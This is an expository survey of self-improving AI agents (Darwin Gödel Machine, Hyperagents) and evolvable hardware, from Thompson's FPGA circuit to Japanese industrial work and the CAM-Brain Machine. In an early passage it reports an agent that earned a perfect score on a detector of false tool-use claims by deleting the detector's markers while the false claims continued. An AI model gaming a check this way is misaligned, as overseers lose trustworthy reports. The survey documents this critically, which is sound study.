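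To test whether self-rewriting mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent made every modification, so its descendants could become better programmers but could not use that skill on their own code. Two other versions changed how parents were selected. The table gives the best scores on the task subsets used during the search, where the original agent scored 20.0% and 14.0%.

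| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, always modifies the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the original agent did all the rewriting, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points. Letting improved agents do the rewriting added another 11. In the full system, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made them all. This is direct evidence that the improved agents were also better at improving agents.

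Three things limit what the 11-point difference shows. Both versions ran for the same number of rounds, but a full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while a run with the fixed agent cost about $10,000. The researchers repeated the full system only on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The selection rule, which people wrote and the system could not edit, also mattered at least as much as the self-rewriting. Always choosing the best agent lowered the score nearly as much as keeping the modifying agent fixed, and removing the archive lowered it far more.

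Zhang and colleagues also tried their best agents with other language models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench agent scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the first agent. The Polyglot agent had used OpenAI's o3-mini for its test tasks during the search, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet it scored 36.8%, barely above the first agent's 35.6%. The researchers read both results as signs of general improvement, but the second suggests that the agents had partly learned to work around the weaknesses of one particular model.

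The evaluator was no safer from manipulation than Eurisko's. The prompt for the diagnosis step included the benchmark's private tests, which could have leaked into the proposals, although the researchers read the changes and found no hard-coded answers. In a side experiment, they asked the system to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector looked for, without stopping the false claims.

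### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine was judged on a programming benchmark, and rewriting an agent is also a programming task, so an agent with a higher score is probably better at rewriting agents too. Other tasks have no such link, since a program that gets better at writing poetry doesn't get better at editing its own code. The system's designers had also fixed the step that proposed new features and tailored it to programming. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove both restrictions.

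A *hyperagent* is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent modifies the program, including the meta agent's own code. The first meta agent was little more than a language model with two tools and the instruction to modify any part of the code. It had access to the archive and all earlier scores, but no guidance on what to look for.

The researchers ran the system on two tasks together for 100 rounds. In one, the agent had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In the other, it had to write a *reward function*, the formula from which a simulated four-legged robot learns to move. The agents practised writing reward functions for walking forward, and in the final test they had to write one that made the robot raise its body as high as possible. The scores below are medians of five runs on test tasks the system had not seen.

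| Version | Paper decisions | Robot reward |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| First meta agent makes every modification | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand for each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The hyperagents' lead over the customised Darwin Gödel Machine is not statistically significant. The result is still useful because researchers had rewritten that system's feature-proposing step for each task, while the hyperagents had to develop their own methods. On Polyglot, the hyperagents' score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, about as large a gain as their predecessor's.

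The scores of zero exaggerate the differences. The first agent scored zero on paper decisions because it gave its answers in the wrong format. A language model guessing in the right format would have scored much higher, so part of the early progress was just finding out how to submit an answer.

The meta agents also changed how they worked. Some wrote code to record each generation's scores and calculate whether they were rising. Others kept notes, which later meta agents read before making changes. In one run, a meta agent wrote that generation 55 was the most accurate on papers but rejected too many, while generation 64 was better balanced. It added that the next version should try to combine the two.

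To test whether such habits were useful in general, Zhang and colleagues moved the evolved agents to a new task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. They kept the meta agent fixed, let it produce 50 new task agents, and measured how far the best of them improved on the starting score. The median gain was 0.0 with the first meta agent and 0.630 with an evolved hyperagent. Transferring only the evolved meta agent gave 0.620, while transferring only the evolved task agent gave 0.100. Almost all of the benefit came from the part that makes improvements, and agents from the customised Darwin Gödel Machine showed no such benefit.

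This test is a better measurement of an improved improver than the earlier one, because the meta agent faced a task it had not been trained on. It has the same weakness as the table, since the starting agent again scored zero for using the wrong format. It also stops short of recursion, because *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* requires an improved improver to help produce its own next improvement, and the meta agent was not allowed to change in this test.

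Outside the two agents, the researchers kept the language models, the tasks, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents fixed. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report preliminary results in which the system edits that rule as well. They say their findings do not establish self-accelerating improvement. Chen and colleagues would class the work as *bounded self-refinement*, which improves a system against a fixed outside evaluator. In open-ended improvement, the criteria can change too.

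Another experiment ran for 200 rounds and let the meta agent keep changing during the grading task. Hyperagents that had already evolved on other tasks improved faster at first than those that started from scratch, but they finished at 0.640 against 0.610, a difference small enough to be chance. If improvements to the meta agent compounded, the gap between the two groups should have grown.

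## Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit

The learning programs all ran on processors with fixed circuits. In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, applied a genetic algorithm to the circuit itself. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes this as the first intrinsic evolution of an FPGA's configuration.

Thompson tested candidates on the real chip and not in simulation because he wanted to see whether a genetic algorithm could use physical behaviour that conventional design rules exclude. Engineers can't calculate how every piece of metal and silicon in a circuit affects every other piece, so they divide the circuit into modules, limit how the modules interact, and usually synchronise everything with a clock. A genetic algorithm needs only a measurement of what the circuit does, so Thompson dropped these rules. A simulator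 would have brought many of them back, because it reproduces only the behaviour that its programmers have modelled.

### A hundred cells and no clock

The chip was a Xilinx XC6216, which had 4,096 cells in a square grid. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner. Each cell could exchange signals with its four neighbours and compute any logical function of two inputs. Eighteen configuration bits set what a cell computed and what it passed on in each direction, so 1,800 bits described the whole corner. No setting of these bits could damage the chip, so the PC could safely load random strings.

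The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one. Ideally, its output would stay at 5 volts during one tone and 0 volts during the other. A circuit with a clock can do this easily by counting ticks until the input changes, but Thompson supplied no clock and no components outside the chip. A signal crosses one cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while the two waves repeat every millisecond and every tenth of a millisecond. The circuit therefore had to distinguish intervals at least 20,000 times longer than the response time of its parts. Thompson writes that many people thought this would not be possible.

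A desktop PC ran the genetic algorithm, starting with 50 random strings. Each new generation kept the best string unchanged and filled the other 49 places with offspring, mostly from higher-ranked parents. The program used crossover 70% of the time, and mutation flipped an average of 2.7 bits per string.

### A score for partial success

To score a candidate, the PC loaded it into the chip and played ten half-second bursts, five of each tone, in random order. An analogue circuit called an integrator added up the output voltage over each burst, which gave a reading *i* for that burst. Leaving out a constant factor, which makes no difference when selection goes by rank, the formula was

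fitness = | *k*₁ × (sum of *i* over the 1 kHz bursts) − *k*₂ × (sum of *i* over the 10 kHz bursts) |.

Thompson set *k*₁ to 1/30,730.746 and *k*₂ to 1/30,527.973 to correct for a flaw in the measurement. A circuit that merely copied its input to its output gave readings for the two tones that differed by about 0.7%, judging from the constants. When both constants were 1, these circuits earned a small score and the population never evolved past them. After the correction, they scored zero.

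In earlier experiments, which failed, Thompson had checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold voltage between a logical 0 and a logical 1. Suppose the threshold is 2.5 volts and a mutation makes the output average 3.2 volts for one tone and 3.0 for the other. The circuit has begun to respond to frequency, but a threshold test gives 1 for both tones, so selection can't favour it. The integrator detects the 0.2-volt difference. No circuit in the starting population could do any part of the task, so the search needed a score that rose with very small improvements, much as Avida's populations needed intermediate rewards.

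An oscilloscope on the output pin showed how the best circuit changed.

| Generation | Output during 1 kHz | Output during 10 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Constant 5 V | Constant 5 V |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | High, with occasional low pulses | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,100 | Almost perfectly high | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,400 | Mostly high, with strange waveforms | Mostly low, with strange waveforms |
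| 2,800 | Low | High, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Low | High |

Between generations 1,400 and 2,800, the output switched from high for the slow tone to high for the fast one. The switch didn't lower the fitness score, because the formula takes the absolute value of the difference between the outputs for the two tones. Thompson recommends leaving such choices open, since a problem with more solutions is easier to solve.

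Thompson remarks that the waveforms at generation 2,550 "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". A logic gate is an amplifier that drives its output so strongly towards high or low that engineers who follow the usual rules can treat it as a 1 or a 0. In uncontrolled feedback loops, gates also produce voltages in between, and the score did not penalise a circuit for using them. Rare spikes remained at generation 3,500 and disappeared at around 4,100. He let the run continue to about generation 5,000 and saw no further change in the best circuit.

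The strings in Thompson's population had become nearly alike before their scores began to rise. In the usual theory of genetic algorithms, a search is more or less over by that point. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands explain in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* how such a population can keep changing through neutral mutations, which leave the score unchanged. Suppose a two-bit string scores 1 only when both bits are 1. Changing 00 to 01 doesn't raise the score, but 11 is then only one flip away. Gordon and Bentley report in *On Evolvable Hardware*, a review of the field, that a later analysis found this kind of drift in Thompson's run.

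### Cells with no wire to the output

The final circuit was full of feedback loops and had no recognisable modules. Thompson traced the wires back from the output and ruled out about half of the circuit. To find out which of the remaining parts mattered, he wrote a program that picked a cell at random, held its output at 0 or 1, and tested the circuit again. If the score did not drop, the program kept that output constant and picked another cell. Some effects were too small for the automatic test, so he also watched the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time. He was left with 32 cells whose outputs he could not hold constant without making the circuit perform worse.

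Some of these cells had no wired path by which they could affect the output. Fixing one in the top left corner caused only a few stray pulses or a slight delay. Fixing another, at the bottom right, degraded the circuit severely, although no other cell received the result it computed. Two working connections did pass through this cell. Thompson suggested that the cells influenced their immediate neighbours through the shared power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

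Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell then spent months analysing the circuit. They found that the unconnected cells lay on or beside the paths of a few signals whose timing was critical. They also found that while the input was high, the whole circuit settled into a fixed state within tens of nanoseconds. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input going low, the output took a value that depended on how long the input had been high. Some part of the chip must have kept a trace of the elapsed time, but they found no sign of activity in the power consumption or the internal signals. They guessed that a small electric charge was slowly building up or draining away, but could not confirm it. A digital simulation of the circuit did not work, and neither did a copy built from separate chips.

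With the chip at 31.2 °C, its usual temperature during the run, the output was steady for every frequency above 4.5 kHz and every frequency below 1.6 kHz. The circuit could therefore separate high frequencies from low ones, not only the two tones used during its evolution. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the boundary shifted and the output for one of the tones began to flicker. The circuit worked perfectly over the range of about 10 °C that occurred while the population evolved.

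Thompson also loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 area of the same chip. The best circuit's score dropped by about 7%. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there without any changes, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. When he moved the new population back to the original corner, its best circuit also lost some of its score, but another member worked perfectly. The evaluator had measured circuits on only one patch of silicon in one room, so it could not favour a circuit that would work elsewhere.

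Popular accounts often go further than Thompson did. He counted 32 working cells and describes most of the effects of disabling the unconnected ones as slight, but one widely circulated account gives the number as 37 and claims that disabling any one of the unconnected cells destroyed the circuit's ability to tell the tones apart. In the original paper, Thompson reports only the move within one chip and the loss of 7%, and when he later tried another chip of the same type, he found reduced performance there too. Popular accounts commonly say instead that the circuit failed completely on any other chip. Discover magazine brought up the work in a conversation about whether people will come to attribute consciousness to evolved robots, a subject Thompson did not want to discuss.

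### Two weeks of testing

Each score took about five seconds to measure, so testing 50 candidates in each of 5,000 generations, or 250,000 tests, comes to about 14.5 days. Thompson says the whole experiment took two to three weeks, and that selection, breeding and loading the chip took a negligible share of that time.

A faster PC would therefore have saved almost no time. A better search program would have helped only if it needed fewer tests, and a better test only if it was shorter. Thompson did not know whether shorter tests would have worked, because they might have made the scores too noisy to show the small improvements the search depended on. He expected much faster progress on tasks that take less time to perform. If a test took 5 milliseconds instead of 5 seconds, the same 250,000 tests would take 21 minutes, and the time to load each candidate would start to matter.

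The search program ran on the PC, and the evolved circuit had no part in running it. A tone discriminator could not have helped, since choosing parents and flipping bits do not involve telling tones apart. The search followed the same rules at the same pace at generation 5,000 as at the start. Thompson worked on another project while it ran, so the search took none of his time. But he had needed several attempts to find a score that worked, and he warns that developing one can be a hard problem in itself.

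### Circuits that work on more than one chip

One way to keep a circuit from adapting too closely to its surroundings is to vary them during evolution. In the original paper, Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and scoring it on all of them. The chips could run in parallel, so this need not take longer. Thompson (1998) pursued the plan in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution*, using an apparatus he called the Evolvatron.

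According to Gordon and Bentley, Thompson further evolved the final population of the tone experiment on five chips, which he kept at the limits of the conditions he wanted the circuit to tolerate. These conditions included temperature, supply voltage, the chip's packaging, the load on its output and the circuit's position. Some robustness evolved in four of the five cases. This is encouraging, although nobody can test a circuit under every combination of conditions, and five chips are a small sample of those a manufacturer will make.

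In another experiment, Thompson and Layzell again tested candidates under varied conditions, but also supplied a 6 MHz clock signal that the circuit could use or ignore. The evolved circuit used it. This time a purely digital simulation reproduced the circuit's behaviour exactly, so the circuit did not depend on the unexplained physical effects that the first one had exploited. Thompson and Layzell had not required a digital design. Having to work everywhere probably favoured one, since chip makers try to keep digital behaviour constant from chip to chip, but the clock alone may have made the difference. The result still limits the hope behind the original experiment, because using a chip's individual quirks saves components, and a circuit that has to run on many chips can use fewer of those quirks.

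### Why the work stalled

Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 family soon after these experiments, and researchers could not simply switch to another FPGA, as Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) explain in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*. Xilinx had published the XC6200's bitstream format, so researchers knew exactly which bit controlled which part of the chip. Manufacturers then stopped documenting their formats and began to encrypt bitstreams for commercial reasons. Many FPGAs load their bitstream from external memory each time they are switched on, so anyone who can read that memory can copy the product, as the electronics magazine Elektor explains. Without a documented format, a genetic algorithm can't work on the configuration bits in any controlled way.

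Commercial FPGAs had never been ideal for this research, and Layzell had already built a replacement at Sussex. *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’* (Layzell, 1998) explains that researchers could not choose a commercial chip's basic components and could reach only a small part of it with test equipment. Others considered different materials. According to New Electronics' *Programmable matter could make evolutionary hardware a reality*, researchers proposed liquid crystals, and in 2014 Mark Massey and colleagues at the University of Durham tried carbon nanotubes. But the field had looked quiet from outside in 2012, when Clarke (2012), in *Whatever happened to evolvable hardware?*, recalled his excitement about Thompson's work and asked where it had gone.

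Whitley and colleagues blame the loss of the XC6200 chip for the end of these experiments, and complain that later explanations focus instead on the difficulty of scaling up and the length of the tests. They were trying to revive the method, so they had reason to prefer a cause that new hardware could remove. The loss of the chip explains why this kind of experiment stopped so abruptly, but not why evolved circuits stayed small, because researchers who worked in simulation and didn't need the chip also had trouble with size.

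One difficulty is the number of possible designs. Thompson's 1,800 bits allow about 10^542 configurations, and a corner with sides twice as long would need 7,200 bits and allow about 10^2167. His search still succeeded after a quarter of a million tests, because it needed only a path of small or neutral steps to a good circuit, however many bad circuits there were elsewhere. The number of bits doesn't show whether larger and more useful circuits have such paths. Engineers in Japan, who wanted evolvable chips for industrial products, tried to make the search easier by using larger building blocks. Thompson argued that this could make the search harder, because coarser blocks make each change to the circuit bigger and leave fewer small improvements to find. In the extreme case, he argued, the search is no better than guessing.

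Testing is the harder problem. The tone discriminator had one input and only had to tell two tones apart. A circuit that computes with binary numbers has to give the correct output for every combination of its inputs, and each extra input doubles the number of combinations. Gordon and Bentley give the example of a circuit with 80 inputs. At a million tests a second, testing every combination once would take about 38 billion years, and a genetic algorithm would have to do that for each candidate circuit.

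One response is to test only a sample of the combinations and hope that the circuit gets the others right. Julian Miller and Peter Thomson tried this with a circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers, which has only 64 combinations of inputs. When they tested circuits on a fixed subset of these, the search never produced one that multiplied correctly in general. Drawing a new random subset for every generation didn't help either. They had more success with circuits that calculate square roots, provided that the missing cases affected only the least important digits, so that an approximate answer was good enough. The genetic algorithm was guided only by the score, whereas engineers who design a multiplier by hand reason about why it works and so don't have to try every case.

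### Replications on the iCE40

Intrinsic evolution on FPGAs became practical again because volunteers with other aims worked out the bitstream format of the Lattice iCE40, a cheap, low-power FPGA. They demonstrated their results at a hackers' congress in Hamburg in 2015. Project IceStorm, which publishes the format and free tools for using it, chose this chip because its structure is simple and regular.

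Whitley and colleagues used 96 of its logic blocks, close to Thompson's 100. Each block has 864 configuration bits, far more than a cell of the XC6216, so they let the search change only a few bits per block. They began with an easy task, making the output voltage swing as widely as possible, and the score rose over 100 generations. Then they evolved an oscillator with a set frequency, which Thompson had also done before the tone discriminator. The best circuit reached the maximum score after about 75 generations, but its frequency wandered by as much as 100 Hz from the target in later measurements. The score depended on the number of pulses in one second of output, so a circuit could reach the maximum without a regular rhythm.

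They also checked how much supposedly identical chips differ. A simple oscillator they had designed by hand ran at between 9.37 and 9.91 MHz on four chips of the same model, a spread of almost 6%. The evolved oscillator gave no output on two other chips, and on a third it ran at around 30 kHz with a different waveform. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output stopped, and normal behaviour returned when the chip cooled. These failures are much closer to the popular story about Thompson's circuit than the 7% loss he reported. However, they come from a different task on a different chip, and the oscillator was unsteady even on the chip where it evolved.

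In 2021 Whitley and colleagues were still working on the tone discriminator. *BitstreamEvolution*, the open-source software that continues their project, offers scores based on pulse counts and voltage changes but lists none for telling tones apart. Another team succeeded first, and *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports that its tone discriminator evolved on an iCE40 in a deliberate repetition of Thompson's experiment. His result therefore probably did not depend on a peculiarity of the XC6216.

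The 2022 team could also load new configurations more than 130 times as fast as earlier projects. Whitley and colleagues had needed about 3.5 seconds to load each candidate, which they call by far their most limiting obstacle. At that rate, loading the 250,000 candidates in Thompson's run would take ten days, not counting tests. If the 130-fold gain applies to their figure, loading them would take less than two hours. But five-second tests like Thompson's would still take two weeks on one chip.

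## Evolvable hardware in Japanese industrial research

While Thompson's experiment tested what a search could find in a chip's physics, Japanese research tied evolvable hardware to practical uses from early on. Tetsuya Higuchi of the Electrotechnical Laboratory, a government institute in Tsukuba, Hugo de Garis and others wrote a 1993 paper that presented evolvable hardware as a first step towards a "Darwin machine". Higuchi's group then looked for products that would work better if one small circuit could adjust itself, while de Garis, at the ATR laboratories in Kyoto, wanted to build an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001.

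### A genetic algorithm on the chip

Like Thompson's apparatus, most evolvable hardware needed a separate computer to run the genetic algorithm. This was impractical for an artificial hand, which has to be the size of a real one. The hand also has to weigh less than 700 grams, according to *An Evolvable Hardware Chip and Its Application* (Kajitani, Hoshino and colleagues, 1999). Higuchi's group therefore put the genetic algorithm on the same chip as the circuit it configured.

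That circuit was a *programmable logic array*. Each row of the array outputs 1 only when certain inputs have certain values, for example when the first is 1 and the third is 0. Each output of the array is 1 when at least one of the rows connected to it is 1. The configuration bits set these connections. The chip contained two arrays, so it could test two candidates at once. It also had circuits for crossover, mutation and scoring, and memory for the candidates and the examples.

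Higuchi's lecture slides, *Evolvable Hardware Applications*, compare the chip with a program that did the same work on a 1.2 GHz PC.

| Step | Chip, microseconds | PC, microseconds | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossover and mutation | 12.6 | 78.9 | 6.3 |
| Calculating the score | 68.2 | 3,560 | 52.2 |
| One complete evaluation | 94.8 | 3,670 | 38.7 |

The chip's dedicated circuits made it faster than the PC overall, even though its 33 MHz clock was about 36 times slower. The PC spent 97% of its time on scoring, so most of the speedup came from scoring faster.

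### The artificial hand

The prosthetic hand picks up electrical signals from the remaining muscles in the wearer's arm, and its controller has to identify the intended movement. These signals differ from person to person. People usually needed almost a month of practice before they could control a hand with several movements, and Kajitani and colleagues wanted the hand to learn the wearer's signals instead.

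To train it, the wearer imagined a movement, tensed the muscles and pressed a key for that movement, which recorded ten examples. A candidate circuit's score was the share of examples it classified correctly. When a candidate got an example wrong, the genetic algorithm sometimes overwrote part of the candidate's bit string with bits derived from that example. For instance, if the input 1001 should produce the output 10, the new bits could create a row that recognises 1001 and connect it to the first output. Random mutation would usually need many attempts to do that.

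Three people tried the method with six movements. After 60 examples and five minutes of search, the circuits chose the intended movement 57% of the time on average. Each person then recorded ten more examples of each of the three movements with the worst results. After another five minutes of search, the average rose to 81.0%. Kajitani and colleagues compared this with 81.5% for neural networks, a figure from an earlier study, and called their chip a viable alternative.

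This evidence is thin. It comes from only three people, and the neural networks had learned from different recordings. The researchers were also still debugging the chip, so they used a simulation of it on a PC instead.

*Classification of Electromyographic Signals*, by Kaufmann, Glette and colleagues, reports that the early Japanese chip could learn in 800 milliseconds, much faster than a neural network, but that its data set may have been too small to test accuracy fairly. The researchers ran a longer test with two newer kinds of evolved circuit, both of which had outperformed a simulated reconstruction of the Japanese design. One person recorded eleven movements in 121 sessions over three weeks. The researchers trained each method on five consecutive sessions, roughly a day's recordings, and tested it on the next one.

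| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between categories | 9.00% |
| Neural network | 10.44% |
| Nearest neighbour, which compares each signal with stored examples | 10.45% |
| Evolved circuit built from number comparisons | 13.72% |
| Evolved circuit built from logic gates | 16.48% |
| Decision tree | 17.91% |

The better evolved circuit made about one and a half times as many errors as the support vector machine. Kaufmann and colleagues still consider evolved circuits competitive, because the results are fairly close and a battery-powered hand needs a small, fast controller. They also cite research in which complex hand movements began to worsen once accuracy fell below 85%. The two evolved circuits reached 86.3% and 83.5%, just above and just below that level.

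The same recordings support the idea that the hand should keep adapting. A support vector machine trained only on the first five sessions made errors 26.2% of the time, nearly three times as often as one retrained on recent sessions. But this result also shows that an ordinary classifier can follow a wearer's changing signals if it is retrained, which removes one reason to prefer evolvable hardware. The remaining reason is an advantage in size, speed and power consumption, which Kaufmann and colleagues argued for in general terms but did not measure against hardware versions of the other methods.

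In 1999, Kajitani and colleagues reported plans to sell the hand and said the medical department of Hokkaido University had decided to adopt it for treatment. Higuchi's later slides, *Evolvable Hardware and its industrial applications*, show a 400-gram hand in clinical evaluation. Its two motors opened and closed the fingers and bent the wrist back and forth, so it could perform four of the six movements in the experiment.

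### Repairing manufacturing errors

Higuchi's group found a more natural use for genetic algorithms in compensating for small manufacturing errors in chips. Engineers design the circuit in the usual way, and the algorithm only has to find good values for a limited number of settings.

One such chip was a filter for mobile phones, which had to pass a narrow band of radio frequencies and block those on either side. The position of the band depends on the values of analogue components, and no factory can produce those values exactly. Manufacturers can use larger components, which vary less, or throw away the chips that miss the specification. Higuchi's colleague Masahiro Murakawa and others instead made the filter adjustable and had a genetic algorithm correct each chip after manufacture. In simulation, about 95% of chips met the specification after this correction, though that figure depends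 on how closely the simulated errors resembled real ones. The designers no longer needed such accurate components, so they could also make the filter smaller and reduce its power consumption.

For digital chips, the group adjusted the clock timing. A fast digital chip divides its work into stages, with a register after each stage that stores the result when the clock ticks. Higuchi gives an example with three stages that take 800, 1,000 and 600 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). If all the registers store their results at the same time, the slowest stage limits the clock to one tick every 1,000 picoseconds, or 1 GHz.

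Now suppose the tick reaches the register after the second stage 200 picoseconds late. With a tick every 800 picoseconds, the second stage gets 800 + 200 = 1,000 picoseconds and the third gets 800 − 200 = 600. Both are just enough, so the chip can run at 1.25 GHz, which is 25% faster. The delay moves spare time from the third stage to the second without making any stage faster. The three stages take 800 picoseconds on average, so if the first and last registers keep their timing, no choice of delays can make this chip run faster than 1.25 GHz.

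In a real chip, nobody knows these times exactly, because manufacturing variations change the speed of each stage and make the clock signal reach some registers early or late (*clock skew*). The group therefore put programmable delay circuits into the clock lines, with some steps finer than 30 picoseconds. After manufacture, a genetic algorithm on the test equipment searched for the best delays for each chip. It kept 50 candidates and stopped after 20 generations. It mutated a delay by adding a small random amount instead of flipping a bit.

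Adjusting one chip took 0.94 seconds. Testing the chip took only 0.01 seconds of that, while preparing the settings and test data took 0.55 and calculating the scores took 0.33. In Thompson's experiment, testing took nearly all the time. Here, a faster computer would have sped up the search, but the adjusted chips were small test circuits that played no part in running it.

### What the clock adjustment achieved

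The group built test chips to run at 1 GHz on a 1.2-volt supply. Higuchi reports the *yield*, the share of chips that worked, for one type of circuit at different speeds and voltages.

| Clock speed | Delays | 0.8 V | 0.9 V | 1.0 V | 1.1 V | 1.2 V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 GHz | Before adjustment | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.0 GHz | After adjustment | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
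| 1.25 GHz | Before adjustment | 0% | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.25 GHz | After adjustment | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.4 GHz | Before adjustment | 0% | 0% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| 1.4 GHz | After adjustment | 30% | 60% | 80% | 100% | 90% |

At 0.8 volts and 1.25 GHz, the adjustment raised the yield from 0% to 100%. These are the strongest results from Higuchi's programme because they were measured on real chips. But every yield is a multiple of 10%, so the sample may have been as small as ten chips. It is also odd that the yield fell from 100% to 90% as the voltage rose from 1.1 to 1.2 volts, since circuits normally run faster at a higher voltage. Perhaps the search missed a working setting on one chip.

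The first row further qualifies the result, because all the chips already worked at 0.8 volts at their design speed before adjustment. The adjustment helped only at higher speeds, where it made the low voltage usable.

The claims about power are less solid. AIST (2003), the institute that had absorbed the Electrotechnical Laboratory, announced that lowering the voltage from 1.2 to 0.8 had cut power consumption by 54%. Higuchi's slides derive a saving from a standard formula,

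*P* = *αfV*² + *βV*,

where *P* is the power, *f* the clock speed, *V* the voltage, and *α* and *β* are roughly constant. Lowering *V* by a third reduces the first term to 4/9 of its former value, a saving of 56%, and the second term by only a third. A total saving of 54% is what one would expect if the first term made up about 93% of the power. Directly below this, the slides give a result of 75% without explaining it. No mixture of the two terms can produce a saving that large.

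The group was more careful when summarising the work for other engineers. *A Post-Silicon Clock Timing Adjustment Using Genetic Algorithms* and *Post-fabrication clock-timing adjustment using genetic algorithms* (2004), both by Takahashi, Kasai and colleagues, claim a 33% reduction in supply voltage and give no figure for power. The 33% is therefore the figure to rely on, and the 54% is probably an estimate calculated from it. A later image-processing chip with 1,031 programmable delays had a reported power saving of more than 15%.

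Both papers also claim a 21% shorter design time, based on an exercise with a memory controller in which the total fell from 109 to 86 person-days. Designers could spend less time on the chip's layout if they knew its timing would be corrected later. Two of the largest jobs, designing the logic and preparing the library of standard parts, took as long as before.

Some adjusted chips worked less accurately than expected because the search had accepted delays that only just passed its tests, so a small change in conditions could cause errors. Thompson's evolved circuits had a similar weakness. In *Post-fabrication Clock-timing Adjustment for Digital LSIs Ensuring Operational Timing Margins*, Susa, Murakawa and colleagues changed the method to leave some time to spare, and in simulation it still improved the yield.

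Other improvements to the search also came from engineers. In *A GA hardware engine for post-fabrication clock-timing adjustment*, Kajitani, Murakawa and colleagues (2003) built the genetic algorithm into an FPGA and modified the algorithm, which improved yields by up to 31%. For larger chips, Susa, Murakawa and colleagues, in *Speeding Up Technique for Post-fabrication Clock-timing Adjustment of Digital LSIs*, limited which delays the search could change and gave it a better starting population. Their simulations suggested that the search could adjust a circuit with 1,031 registers in a few seconds.

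It is less clear how much evolution contributed to these results. Intel's processors already had circuits for correcting clock skew, so adjustable clocks were not new. Higuchi compares adjusted chips with unadjusted ones, which shows that adjustment helped. Showing that a genetic algorithm was necessary would require running a simpler search on the same chips for the same length of time.

### From image compression to a product

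The group had an unusual success with software for printers. A printing press can only ink a spot or leave it blank, so it reproduces shades of grey with patterns of tiny dots. At printing resolution, a single page can take hundreds of megabytes.

JBIG2, an international standard for compressing black-and-white images, predicts each pixel from 16 others that the program has already processed. Better predictions make the file smaller. Twelve of the 16 have fixed positions close to the pixel being predicted, and the other four can be moved further away. In a pattern of printed dots, the most informative pixels may be a whole dot or more away, so Higuchi's group proposed letting 12 of the 16 move. The best arrangement depends on the image, and there are too many to try them all, so a genetic algorithm searches for a good one for each image, scoring candidates by compression ratio.

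Higuchi reported that this improved compression by 10 to 25% over ordinary JBIG2 on three test images at several resolutions. A European newspaper page shrank to about 1/61 of its original size, compared with 1/42 under the older JBIG1 standard.

The extended format became an amendment to JBIG2 in 2003. A compressed file records where the reference pixels are, so a program can read it without running a genetic algorithm, and companies could adopt the format without trusting evolved circuits. The Evolvable Systems Research Institute, a company that grew out of AIST, used the method in FilingPro, a program for storing and retrieving page images. Higuchi also lists printing-equipment makers such as Heidelberg, Creo and Fuji Photo Film, but as leading firms in markets he hoped to enter, not as customers.

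All these uses were modest, which probably helped. In each, the search adjusted a limited number of settings, used a score that a machine could calculate quickly, and started from a circuit or file format that already worked reasonably well.

### How the CAM-Brain Machine grew a neural network

De Garis's project had none of these limits. He planned to evolve thousands of small neural networks, called *modules*, and connect them into an artificial brain. His hardware was the CAM-Brain Machine (CAM stands for "cellular automata machine"), which Michael Korkin designed and built at his company Genobyte in Boulder, Colorado. *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains* (de Garis, Korkin and Shimohara, 2000) is the main description. It dates from December 1998, before Genobyte had delivered a machine, so much of it is a forecast.

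A module grew inside a cube of 24 × 24 × 24 = 13,824 cells, each of which exchanged signals with its six neighbours. The cells started blank, except for some at random places that the machine turned into neurons. Each neuron repeatedly sent out two kinds of growth signal. A blank cell that received one became part of a dendrite, a branch that collects signals for the neuron, or of an axon, a branch that carries the neuron's output away. Six bits stored in each cell determined where the growth signal went next, for example straight on, to the left, in three directions at once or nowhere. These bits made up most of the roughly 91,000-bit string that the genetic algorithm evolved.

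Once the branches had grown, the module began to process single-bit signals. Each neuron added or subtracted its incoming signals and fired when the total passed a threshold. The machine converted the resulting string of ones and zeros into a smooth curve and scored the module by how closely the curve matched one that a person had specified.

The genetic algorithm might grow and test 60,000 candidates to evolve one module. Each candidate required up to 1,000 updates of all 13,824 cells, for a total of up to 829 billion cell updates. This took up to 69 minutes on the CAM-8, which MIT researchers had developed in 1989. De Garis and colleagues calculated that evolving 10,000 modules at that rate would take 500 days.

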